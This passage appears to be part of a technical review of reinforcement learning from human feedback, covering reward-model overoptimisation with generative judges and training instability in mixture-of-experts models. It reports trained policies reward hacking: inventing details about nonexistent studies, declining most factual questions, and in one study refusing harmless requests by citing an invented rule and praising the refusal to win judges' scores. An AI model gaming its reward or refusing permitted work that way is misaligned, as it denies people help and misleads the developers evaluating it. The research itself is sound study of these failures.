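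Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a plateau instead. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against reward models from both families for 600 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.005. The gold score was the average of two 8B reward models. In one run it peaked at step 370, then stayed flat while the training score kept rising. By the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the training score had no matching gain in the gold score. The team attributes the plateau to the KL penalty. With a weaker coefficient of 0.001, the gold score fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 at coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05. These were single runs and the fall was small, but its direction fits Gao's finding that a penalty acts like early stopping.

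A flat average can hide large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared a Qwen reward model and a Llama one that were both 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs, but the Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, policies trained against Qwen reward models invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained against Llama reward models did this much less, but they stopped answering most ordinary factual questions. The share left unanswered rose from 10% before reinforcement learning to 67% for the Qwen policy, and from 21% to 98% for the Llama policy. Instead of answering, they typically explained how to look the answer up.

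The policies' tendency to agree with a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed. The reward models neither rewarded nor penalised such agreement, so training did not encourage more of it.

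## Larger generative reward models in the Qwen3 experiments of 2026

The Qwen and Llama reward models in Wang and colleagues' experiments were equally accurate but trained policies that behaved very differently. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov found that the more accurate kind of reward model usually trained the worse policy.

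The Qwen3 experiments of 2026 studied generative reward models, or *judges*, that compare two answers to the same prompt. An *answer-only* judge writes just "A" or "B". A *reasoning* judge writes an analysis of both answers before its verdict, which takes more computation.

### From Reddit votes to trained policies

The task was to write short stories, which no program can check. Human preferences came from LitBench, which pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs and used it as their gold evaluator. This answer-only judge picked the story with more votes in 79% of 1,000 other pairs.

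The gold evaluator then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories. The team used these labels to train answer-only and reasoning Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to reproduce the gold verdicts through supervised fine-tuning, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO. For each pair, a reasoning judge wrote eight analyses and earned 1 point for every one that ended in the gold verdict, whether or not the analysis made sense.

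Judges can favour whichever story comes first, so the team added a bonus for correct verdicts if most of the judge's verdicts were right in both orders. The bonus had no effect because it doubled every correct reward in a group, and GRPO cancelled the doubling when it divided by the group's standard deviation.

GRPO raised the 4B reasoning judge's agreement with the gold evaluator from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating the reasoning of a 32B model gave only 64.7% agreement. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judge did.

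The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO. At each step the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the software discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Most runs lasted about 460 steps. Every 10 steps the team saved a set of stories, and the gold evaluator's comparisons between them gave each set an Elo rating.

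### The reversal in seven of eight settings

The team trained policies with both kinds of judge in eight settings, keeping the policy size and judge size fixed within each setting. The answer-only judge led to a higher peak rating in seven of the eight.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
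| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, so two of the seven wins and the one loss could be noise.

The intervals cover only the randomness in the gold evaluator's comparisons. The team trained one policy per setting with each kind of judge, and a second run might have ended differently. Ratings also varied widely within a run. In a separate test, a policy trained with an untuned reasoning judge gained 128 points between steps 450 and 460, about as much as the average lead in the table. A run's peak rating can therefore be luck. The average of each run's five best ratings is less affected by luck and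 gives the same seven-to-one result, with an average lead of 107 points.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak ratings by the end of training, losing 130 Elo points on average, compared with 60 for policies trained with answer-only judges. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while the rating from the training judge kept rising. Gao and colleagues had measured the same kind of overoptimisation with ordinary reward models.

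The mismatch between judge accuracy and policy quality also appeared within the training of a single judge. The team saved a 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. By the gold evaluator's standard, the version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the more accurate final version.

### Why a more accurate judge might train a worse policy

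Accuracy counts a judge's mistakes, but their effect on the policy depends on where they fall. Let $\Delta$ be the policy's log-probability for the better story minus that for the worse one, with both measured relative to the reference model. With a correct label the DPO loss is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula. With the wrong label it is $-\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, and the difference between them is

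$$-\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta) + \ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) = \beta\Delta$$

Each wrong label therefore pushes towards a smaller $\Delta$, that is, towards the worse story. Suppose two judges are both right 80% of the time. One makes its mistakes at random, so the pushes point in many directions and largely cancel. The other's mistakes always favour stories with a twist ending, so they all push the same way and the policy learns to end every story with a twist.

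The accuracy test also used stories written by people, while in training the judges compared stories written by a policy that kept changing. Reasoning judges may lose more accuracy from this shift. GRPO rewarded them only for the verdict, so they could have learned arguments that happen to work on Reddit stories and fail elsewhere. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, which they could not test because their records don't reliably link each verdict to the stories judged.

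### Judge size, policy size and the KL coefficient

Increasing the size of an answer-only judge produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. For a 4B policy, the average of the five best ratings was 1467 with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. The gap between 1467 and 1630 corresponds to a win rate of about 72% for the higher-rated policies. Larger reasoning judges helped less consistently. The average was 1488 with an 8B reasoning judge but 1437 with a 14B one.

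In a formula fitted to all 16 runs, doubling the size of an answer-only judge adds 136 Elo points, and doubling the size of the policy adds 176. The formula explains 95% of the variation, but it has six coefficients for 16 runs, so the close fit is weak evidence that it holds at other sizes.

Larger policies also got higher ratings with a 4B answer-only judge. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline much sooner. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of training, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. A stopping point based on the 4B policy would therefore have been far too late for the 8B policy.

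Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly affected the KL divergence at which quality peaked. That finding and the Qwen3 result could both be true if an 8B policy moves further from the reference model with each step. The KL records from the Qwen3 runs are too incomplete to check this.

Weakening the KL constraint by lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122. But those runs used an answer-only judge and lasted only about 260 steps. In the main experiments, the 4B policy with a 4B answer-only judge didn't peak until step 420, so the test may have ended before a weak constraint could do any harm.

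### One opening line in 94% of the stories

The highly rated stories were sometimes nearly interchangeable. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from the run's best point shared the same opening line. These stories also repeated whole lines more often than those from the matching run with a reasoning judge, although the team saw styles converge with both kinds of judge.

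The judge never compares stories written for different prompts, so it can't detect that the policy begins all of them alike. The DPO loss doesn't correct this either, because it depends on the difference between the two stories' log-probabilities, and an opening line shared by both stories in a pair cancels out. Once nearly all stories share the opening, training on most pairs doesn't directly push the policy to drop it or to keep it. This explains why the habit could persist, but not how it began.

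A team that watched only the ratings would have missed the shared line. Reading 20 stories side by side, or counting repeated first lines with a short program, would have revealed it.

### How far the result depends on the gold evaluator

Raychev and colleagues list many limitations of their result. The gold evaluator is a model trained on Reddit votes, and its 79% agreement with those votes was measured on stories by people, not on stories by a heavily optimised policy. The team tested the gold evaluator, the judges and the policies on the same 1,000 story pairs or their prompts, so these tests are not independent. The main experiments used only Qwen3 models, and the only task was creative writing. The team did not try PPO or best-of-n sampling.

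The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as reasoning, since one learned through supervised fine-tuning and the other through GRPO. Either difference could explain the gap. Some of the original settings are also uncertain. For example, the description of the experiments gives a limit of 2,048 tokens per story, but the surviving launch script gives 1,500.

The team also had another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare the best stories from the two recipes. It preferred the answer-only recipe's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). It did so in 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges used in training had 4 billion parameters and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

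The team calls this check inconclusive, and it can't show which recipe is better, but it is evidence against a lead as large as the one measured with the gold evaluator. The leads of 135 and 269 Elo points in these two settings imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, or roughly 60 wins out of 80 overall. Much of the measured advantage may therefore reflect preferences specific to the gold evaluator.

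Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it scores an answer. They trained Qwen3 judges on its scores and used them in GRPO runs of up to 1,200 steps. With answer-only judges, the gold score eventually fell in every run, though larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

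An 8B Llama policy got high scores from the gold evaluator by refusing harmless requests, citing an invented rule as the reason and then praising its own refusal. The researchers discovered this only when they read the answers, and they found the pattern in all 100 examples they inspected. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judged the policy better than Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

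The judges' training explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, then used GRPO. When they skipped the imitation, as Raychev's team had, policies trained against the judges failed in the same way as those trained against answer-only judges.

In both studies, the judges most like the gold evaluator led to the highest gold scores. Answer-only judges did best in Raychev's study, where the gold evaluator was also answer-only, and judges that had copied the gold evaluator's reasoning did best in Liu's. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits the same pattern. A policy trained with a classifier built on a 1.7B model scored 0.643, against 0.594 for one trained with an 8B generative judge, and the classifier needed less than a tenth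 of the judging time. The classifier had learned from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o also graded the policies.

Raychev's team suggests one possible explanation, which is that a fine-tuned judge may slip back towards the preferences of the model it started from when stories become unfamiliar. If the gold evaluator slips in the same direction, the two will agree for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing the gold evaluator with its untuned 32B parent on early and late stories would test part of this idea, but the team has not done so.

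### Smaller gains from size under PPO

Reward model size mattered less in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024). The team, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, used PPO to train a 9B policy against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, which gave numerical scores instead of written verdicts. The policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before RLHF. With four answers per prompt, its average rose to 52.3 with the 9B reward model and 53.5 with the 32B one. With 16 answers per prompt, the larger reward model's advantage shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6.

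The larger reward model helped mainly with reasoning, such as mathematics and code. But the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better on AlignBench, a test of general answers in Chinese from which the team had removed the reasoning questions. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had fitted the noise in the human preference labels.

Hou's benchmarks mostly have fixed correct answers, while Raychev's ratings come from the same evaluator that labelled the judges' training data. A larger judge can raise such a rating by learning that evaluator's preferences more exactly, which would do little to improve a mathematics score. Raychev's judges also started smaller, at 0.6 billion parameters, where there is more room to improve.

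Hou's team found that larger policies gained less from RLHF. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B one. This is consistent with the higher ratings of large policies in the Qwen3 experiments, because Hou's team measured improvement over the starting point, while Raychev's ratings measure the level a policy reaches. A larger policy probably writes better stories before any RLHF.

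The reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 prompts, but benchmark scores improved mostly early on and then levelled off, so the reward was a poor guide to progress. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward models improved answers much more than PPO did. The reward models could therefore identify better answers that the policy had not learned to produce reliably.

### Five million more prompts at ByteDance

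In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance also saw no improvement in test scores when they added five million prompts to an existing set of one million. Scores peaked around step 3,500 and then declined.

The team used a generative reward model that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For mathematics and logic, the reference was a known correct solution. For tasks such as creative writing, an ordinary reward model chose the best of several answers from the supervised model as the reference.

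The policy's answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which suggested that they were better than the reference. The researchers read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and contained patterns of wording that raised the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores. The high scores showed where the reward model was easiest to exploit, though a developer might take them as a sign of a very good policy.

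Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects. They trained first on code, then added mathematics, then everything else. The overall human rating of their larger model, which has about 150 billion parameters, rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

The sources of reward differed in how long they remained useful. Scores kept improving throughout training on tasks where a program checked the answer. When a generative reward model had a correct solution to compare against, scores improved until about step 2,800. Without a correct solution, they improved only until about step 2,100 and then fell. The reference answer made a large difference to the same kind of reward model, which a comparison of judge sizes alone would miss.

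The policy's answers became steadily less varied during training, as measured by entropy, the spread of the policy's probability over possible tokens. The researchers think that the policy first learned coarse differences between answers, which earn rewards easily, and then gave less weight to finer ones. With their selected prompts and new training order, entropy stayed higher than in the baseline run on creative writing and role-play, but fell further on mathematics and code. Lower entropy does less harm where there is one correct answer. In creative writing it could lead to the sort of sameness seen in the Qwen3 stories, although ByteDance's paper doesn't report a shared phrase.

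### What test accuracy can tell a developer

A very inaccurate judge usually trains a worse policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models, reversing a different share of the labels for each so that their quality varied. They treated each model in turn as the gold standard and compared the other nine with it. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, where 1 would mean an identical order, was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy can therefore help to rule out bad candidates. In the Qwen3 experiments too, the trained judges led to much higher peaks than untuned ones.

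Accuracy is much less useful for choosing between good reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models had benchmark scores between 55.5 and 68.5. After PPO, the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy correlated only weakly (0.37) with policy results among generative reward models with accuracies between 73% and 76%. Part of the reason is this narrow range, since other causes can easily outweigh small differences in accuracy. A score that also checked the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.95, but a developer can't calculate it for a judge that gives only an answer.

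Wen and colleagues got better predictions for PPO from test pairs that compared a very good answer with a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor answers worked better for best-of-n. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so a reward model for PPO has to tell good answers apart, which Anthropic's reward models had been weakest at. Collecting five answers per prompt for the test instead of two also improved the predictions, although with a fixed labelling budget the benefit for PPO was not significant. For training a reward model, however, Hou's team got better results from more questions than from more solutions to each question, at the same total number of examples.

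Best-of-n sampling is an easy way to test a reward model because it requires no training, but it can miss problems that appear under PPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three reward models that did about equally well with best-of-n. Under PPO, two of them soon led to worse answers as the policy exploited their errors.

The most direct test is to train a small policy with each candidate reward model and have people, or an evaluator from another model family, compare the results. The trial has to be long, because a 100-step trial would have missed the problems in both Raychev's and Liu's experiments. Raychev's 4B policy with a reasoning judge improved for about 320 steps before it declined, and Liu's policies made their fastest gains with the fake refusals only after 700 steps or more.

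## Instability in large mixture-of-experts policies

The Qwen3 policies that wrote short stories were dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many of the largest language models are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. This saves computation but makes reinforcement learning harder to keep stable.

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small *router* that scores every expert for the current token. Only the few highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Most of the research below uses Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. It has 48 layers, and each uses 8 of its 128 experts per token.

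### How a small update changes the chosen experts

The router either selects an expert or leaves it out, so a small update can make a layer's output jump in a way that doesn't happen in a dense model. Suppose the router selects the top eight experts, and those in eighth and ninth place have scores of 2.001 and 2.000. An update that lowers the eighth expert's score by 0.002 swaps them. The two experts may produce quite different outputs, so the layer's output can jump, and every later layer then receives a different input.

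Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed after each update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. PPO and GRPO both depend on the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, and these ratios fluctuated sharply as the experts changed.

### Two programs, two probabilities

The chosen experts can differ even without an update, because developers usually generate rollouts with one program and calculate updates with another. Generation software such as SGLang or vLLM writes many answers quickly, while training software such as Megatron or FSDP calculates gradients across many chips. Both load the same parameters but add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because of rounding. In bf16, a common number format with eight binary digits of precision, 256 +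 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared a mixture-of-experts model's routing and token probabilities in inference and training software. They generated about 20 million tokens of mathematics answers with SGLang, then calculated each token's probability with Megatron. About 10% of the routers picked different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015 nats per token, compared with 0.0006 for a dense Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one.

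The two 10% figures measure different things, because the Qwen team counted changed experts, while Ma's team counted a router as different if any of its eight choices changed. If most of those routers swapped only one expert, the two programs disagreed on little more than 1% of the choices, so an update probably disturbs the routing much more than rounding does.

Either change makes training *off-policy*, meaning the policy learns from answers that a slightly different policy generated. Developers make this worse when they split a large batch of rollouts into several updates to save time, because the earlier updates change the policy before the later ones use its answers.

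### How small errors compound

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small errors multiply. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.01, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000. The geometric mean of the token ratios, the 1,000th root of their product, is still 1.01.

This happens only if the errors are mostly in the same direction. If each token's ratio is equally likely to be 1% too high or 1% too low, the product usually stays between about 0.7 and 1.4. Rounding errors may largely cancel in this way, but an update by design pushes many tokens in the same direction.

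### The Qwen team's sequence-level ratio

The Qwen team found that training collapses under GRPO were often irreversible. Resuming from an earlier checkpoint did not help, even after the team adjusted the clipping limits, allowed longer answers or changed the prompts.

The team blamed the way GRPO weights tokens. Each answer gets one reward, but GRPO scales each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of that token's new probability to its old one. Suppose a change of experts raises the probability of one token in a bad answer from 0.01 to 0.5. Its ratio is 50, and the clip doesn't apply because the token has a negative advantage and has become more probable. The token then counts 50 times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. This is more likely to happen in longer answers because they contain more tokens.

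The team's first remedy was *routing replay*. The software recorded which experts were chosen before the update and reused them to calculate the new probabilities, so both probabilities in the ratio came from the same sub-networks. GRPO needed this to converge normally on the mixture-of-experts model. Replay takes extra memory and communication, and it may keep the model from using its full capacity.

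Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to the prompt $x$, with token ratios $\rho_t$, it is

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\rho_t\right)$$

GSPO's importance ratio for an answer is the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios. GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens and gives every token in an answer the same weight.

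Because the mean varies so little, the clipping limits have to be very tight. The team let $s$ range from 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO's token ratios. The mean of 1.01 is 25 times as far from 1 as the upper limit is, so GSPO would exclude that answer if its advantage were positive.

*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that averaging over the answer smooths out single routing changes. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) objects that a few extreme tokens may still dominate the result. The tight limits suggest both are partly right. One token that becomes 1.5 times as probable raises the mean of a 1,000-token answer by 0.0004, enough to reach the upper limit by itself. Such a token can remove the whole answer from the update, though it can no longer distort the update with a huge weight.

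GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though it clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens. The team trained a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch, and tested it on competition mathematics and programming. With the same amount of computation, GSPO without replay reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO with replay, and its training stayed stable. The team then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models. The published comparison covers only one model and comes from the method's developers.

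### Replaying the generation program's choices

The Qwen team's original version of replay takes the expert choices from the training program, so it can't remove mismatches with the generation program. Ma and colleagues instead recorded the choices made during generation and reused them in training. The training program still calculates each chosen expert's weight, so the router can continue to learn. Their method halved the KL divergence between the programs, to 0.00075, which is close to the dense model's value, and slowed training by only about 3%.

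They compared this with *truncated importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the training program's probability to the generation program's, capped here at 2. In the following runs, each batch of 2,048 answers produced one update, and training lasted at most 180 steps. Scores are the best averages on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Correction added to GRPO | Fine-tuned model | Base model |
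|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 66.2, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2, no collapse |
| Replay from generation | 71.8, no collapse | 70.7, no collapse |
| Both | 70.1, no collapse | 69.2, no collapse |

With eight updates per batch, GRPO without replay collapsed at step 120. GSPO didn't collapse and scored 66.8, GRPO with replay scored 68.1, and GSPO with replay scored 69.0. The Qwen team had presented GSPO as a way to do without replay, but the two worked slightly better together than either did alone.

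### Why the Qwen team returned to token ratios

The Qwen team called GRPO's token-level objective "ill-posed" in its first paper, but changed its account in December 2025. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that a token-level objective is a reasonable approximation as long as the ratios stay close to 1. If each token's ratio is $1+\delta_t$, the ratio for the whole answer is approximately 1 plus the sum of the $\delta_t$. For a 1,000-token answer in which every $\delta_t$ is 0.001%, the approximation gives 1.01 and the exact product is 1.01005. If every $\delta_t$ is 1%, the approximation gives 11, while the exact product is about 21,000.

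The paper separates the two sources of error. If $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the generation program's probability for a token, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the training program's probability with the same parameters, and $\pi$ the training program's probability after an update, then

$$\frac{\pi}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}} \times \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

The first factor on the right is the mismatch between the programs, and the second is *staleness*, the change in the policy since it generated the answer. Changes in which experts are selected can increase both.

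The team tested this on a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B model with 4,096 mathematics problems, using about 5 to 6 GPU hours per update. To make the mismatch large, it generated answers at lower precision than it used in training. With one update per batch, a simple method that corrected for the mismatch was the most stable. Removing the correction made training collapse quickly. Replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve the results, and it did not prevent the collapse when the correction was missing.

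With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and replay. The original form of replay worked better with two updates per batch, and replay from the generation program worked better with four or eight. Replay trains the policy with experts that its current router might not choose. The team suggests that this drawback outweighs the benefit of replay when staleness is low.

The result for one update per batch contradicts Ma's table, where replay did best. Zheng, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to Ma's shorter runs and higher generation precision. Independent evidence from 2026 favours the Qwen team. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch. GRPO averaged 75.2 on their four benchmarks with or without replay, and 78.9 with truncated importance sampling. *Relax* (2026) reports runs in which replay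 cut the mismatch by about 38% but did not change the reward curve.

The December paper doesn't compare its recipe with GSPO, so it doesn't show whether whole-answer ratios are better once a team has dealt with the mismatch.

### MiniMax's output-layer fix

Another approach is to make the two programs agree more closely. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained a large mixture-of-experts model whose reward did not rise at first. The correlation between the two programs' token probabilities was only about 0.9. The team checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer, which turns the model's final internal values into a score for each possible token. Some of these internal values were very large, so rounding them caused large errors. Calculating this layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99, and the reward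 began to rise.

The problem had not appeared in MiniMax's smaller dense models, so a small trial run with one of those would not have predicted it.

The optimiser's numerical settings also caused trouble. AdamW, the standard algorithm for applying gradients, divides the running average of each gradient by the gradient's typical size plus a small constant, often $10^{-8}$. Most of MiniMax's gradients were smaller than $10^{-14}$, so a constant of $10^{-8}$ would have shrunk the resulting updates at least a millionfold. MiniMax lowered the constant to $10^{-15}$.

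### Whether the mismatch really causes the collapse

A growing mismatch might be a symptom of a failing run instead of its cause. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, generation software that performs its arithmetic in exactly the same order as the training program, so both give identical probabilities. The paper tests whether the mismatch is the cause by running the same training with VeXact and with vLLM.

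On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run's training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280, and its score on competition problems fell from 0.29 to 0.07. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.75 and a competition score of 0.53. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact, so the mismatch can ruin a run even without changes of expert.

GSPO's developers suggested that their method might let a team use the generation program's probabilities directly instead of recalculating them. With GRPO, this shortcut did not solve the problem in the VeXact tests. During the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none when using VeXact. The tests did not address whether the shortcut works better with GSPO.

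In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the mismatch is a fixed numerical fault. They trained dense Qwen3 models and found that the mismatch grew along with gradient noise. A 4-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 300. Most versions of importance sampling only postponed the collapse, but the token-level truncated version prevented it. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch small without changing the software.

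These findings are compatible with VeXact's. Small numerical errors may bias the updates and push the parameters towards regions where the errors are larger, which biases the next updates even more. VeXact breaks this loop by removing the errors, while a lower learning rate does so by shrinking the updates. Zhang's team suggests that some regions amplify the errors because the loss curves sharply there, but has not shown this.

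A low learning rate throughout would waste the early, stable part of training. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a sudden rise in answer length to time the reduction. In their runs, the average length rose from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, long before the collapse. They derived an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Their rule begins to halve the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step where the rise occurred, a factor they chose by experiment.

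### Other corrections from 2026

Correcting the mismatch exactly is risky because a few tokens get enormous weights. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated that for one trained mixture-of-experts model, exact correction raised the upper bound on the gradient estimate's error to more than twenty times its value without correction. They found that extreme mismatches are much more common when training and inference select different experts, while ordinary rounding explains the many small ones.

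A fixed cap on the weights treats tokens unequally. Let $p$ be the training program's probability for a token. If the odds the training program gives it are $m$ times the generation program's, the weight is

$$p + (1-p)\,m$$

When $m$ is 3, a token with a probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 2.8, and one with a probability of 0.99 gets 1.02. A cap of 2 reduces only the first weight, although the mismatch between the programs is the same for both tokens. Yu's team used a cap that falls as $p$ rises, which gave the best average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models it tested.

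Token probabilities also can't reveal every change in routing. Jin and colleagues give the example of two experts that produce the same output for a token. Swapping them leaves every probability unchanged, but the update then trains a different expert. For each answer, their method compares how often the two programs used each expert, and it discards the 8% of answers with the largest differences. Combined with truncated importance sampling, it raised the four-benchmark average from 78.9 to 80.7. When generation and training ran at the same time, which made the answers staler, the combination scored 5.5 points higher than truncated importance sampling alone on two competition benchmarks. *PR2* (2026) addresses staleness by predicting which experts the router will soon select and replaying those.

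The router can also fail by overusing a few experts, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists as a separate cause of collapse. In a case described in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the load on the busiest expert in one layer rose from 6 to 16 times the average within 20 steps, and the share of experts that received almost no tokens rose from 0.5% to 22%. The developers restored only the router's parameters to their values from before reinforcement learning. The load became balanced again and benchmark results stayed the same, so the experts were undamaged. The team then kept the router frozen during reinforcement learning, and performance improved normally.

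### Which signs to log

The *probability gap between the two programs* is the most direct measurement. It should cover extreme tokens as well as the average, because a few tokens can cause most of the damage. In one of Ma's collapsing runs, the share of tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two passed 10% after step 60, about when the run failed. With replay, it stayed below 0.01%. The gap in Zhang's runs also widened at about the same time as the collapse, so it may be more useful for identifying the cause of a collapse than for predicting one.

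Many teams check for a mismatch between the training and generation programs by logging the KL divergence between the policy before and after an update, with both probabilities from the training program. This can miss the mismatch entirely. In a VeXact comparison run with vLLM, the KL divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40. The check has to compare the training program's probabilities with those the generation program recorded when it produced the tokens.

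*Entropy* dropped sharply when the Qwen team removed its correction for the mismatch. It climbed steadily in Ma's stable runs, so a rise isn't necessarily bad. Large fluctuations are more worrying than a slow trend in either direction.

The *gradient norm*, the overall size of the gradient, should tend to fall as a policy fits its training problems. In Zhang's failing runs it rose, which suggests that noise was replacing useful signal. In the VeXact comparison it spiked only after the reward had begun to fall, so a steady gradient norm doesn't show that a run is healthy. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) takes the geometric mean of token ratios but still clips each ratio separately. It reports steadier gradient norms, higher entropy and better scores than GRPO on mixture-of-experts models.

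The *share of clipped tokens* measures how much of the data the update ignores. Its normal level depends on the algorithm, and GSPO's differs from GRPO's by a factor of a hundred. A team can therefore compare it only with earlier steps or with runs that use the same method and clipping limits. A sudden rise could mean that the updates have become too large or that the routing has changed.

Answer length and repetition are also easy to log. MiniMax cut off any answer once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, because such repetitive loops produced large gradients. It also saw the ends of long answers become garbled while perplexity rose. The collapsed policy at Fudan had repeated itself while its perplexity fell, so either a rise or a fall in perplexity is a reason to read samples.

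### What carries over to human-preference rewards

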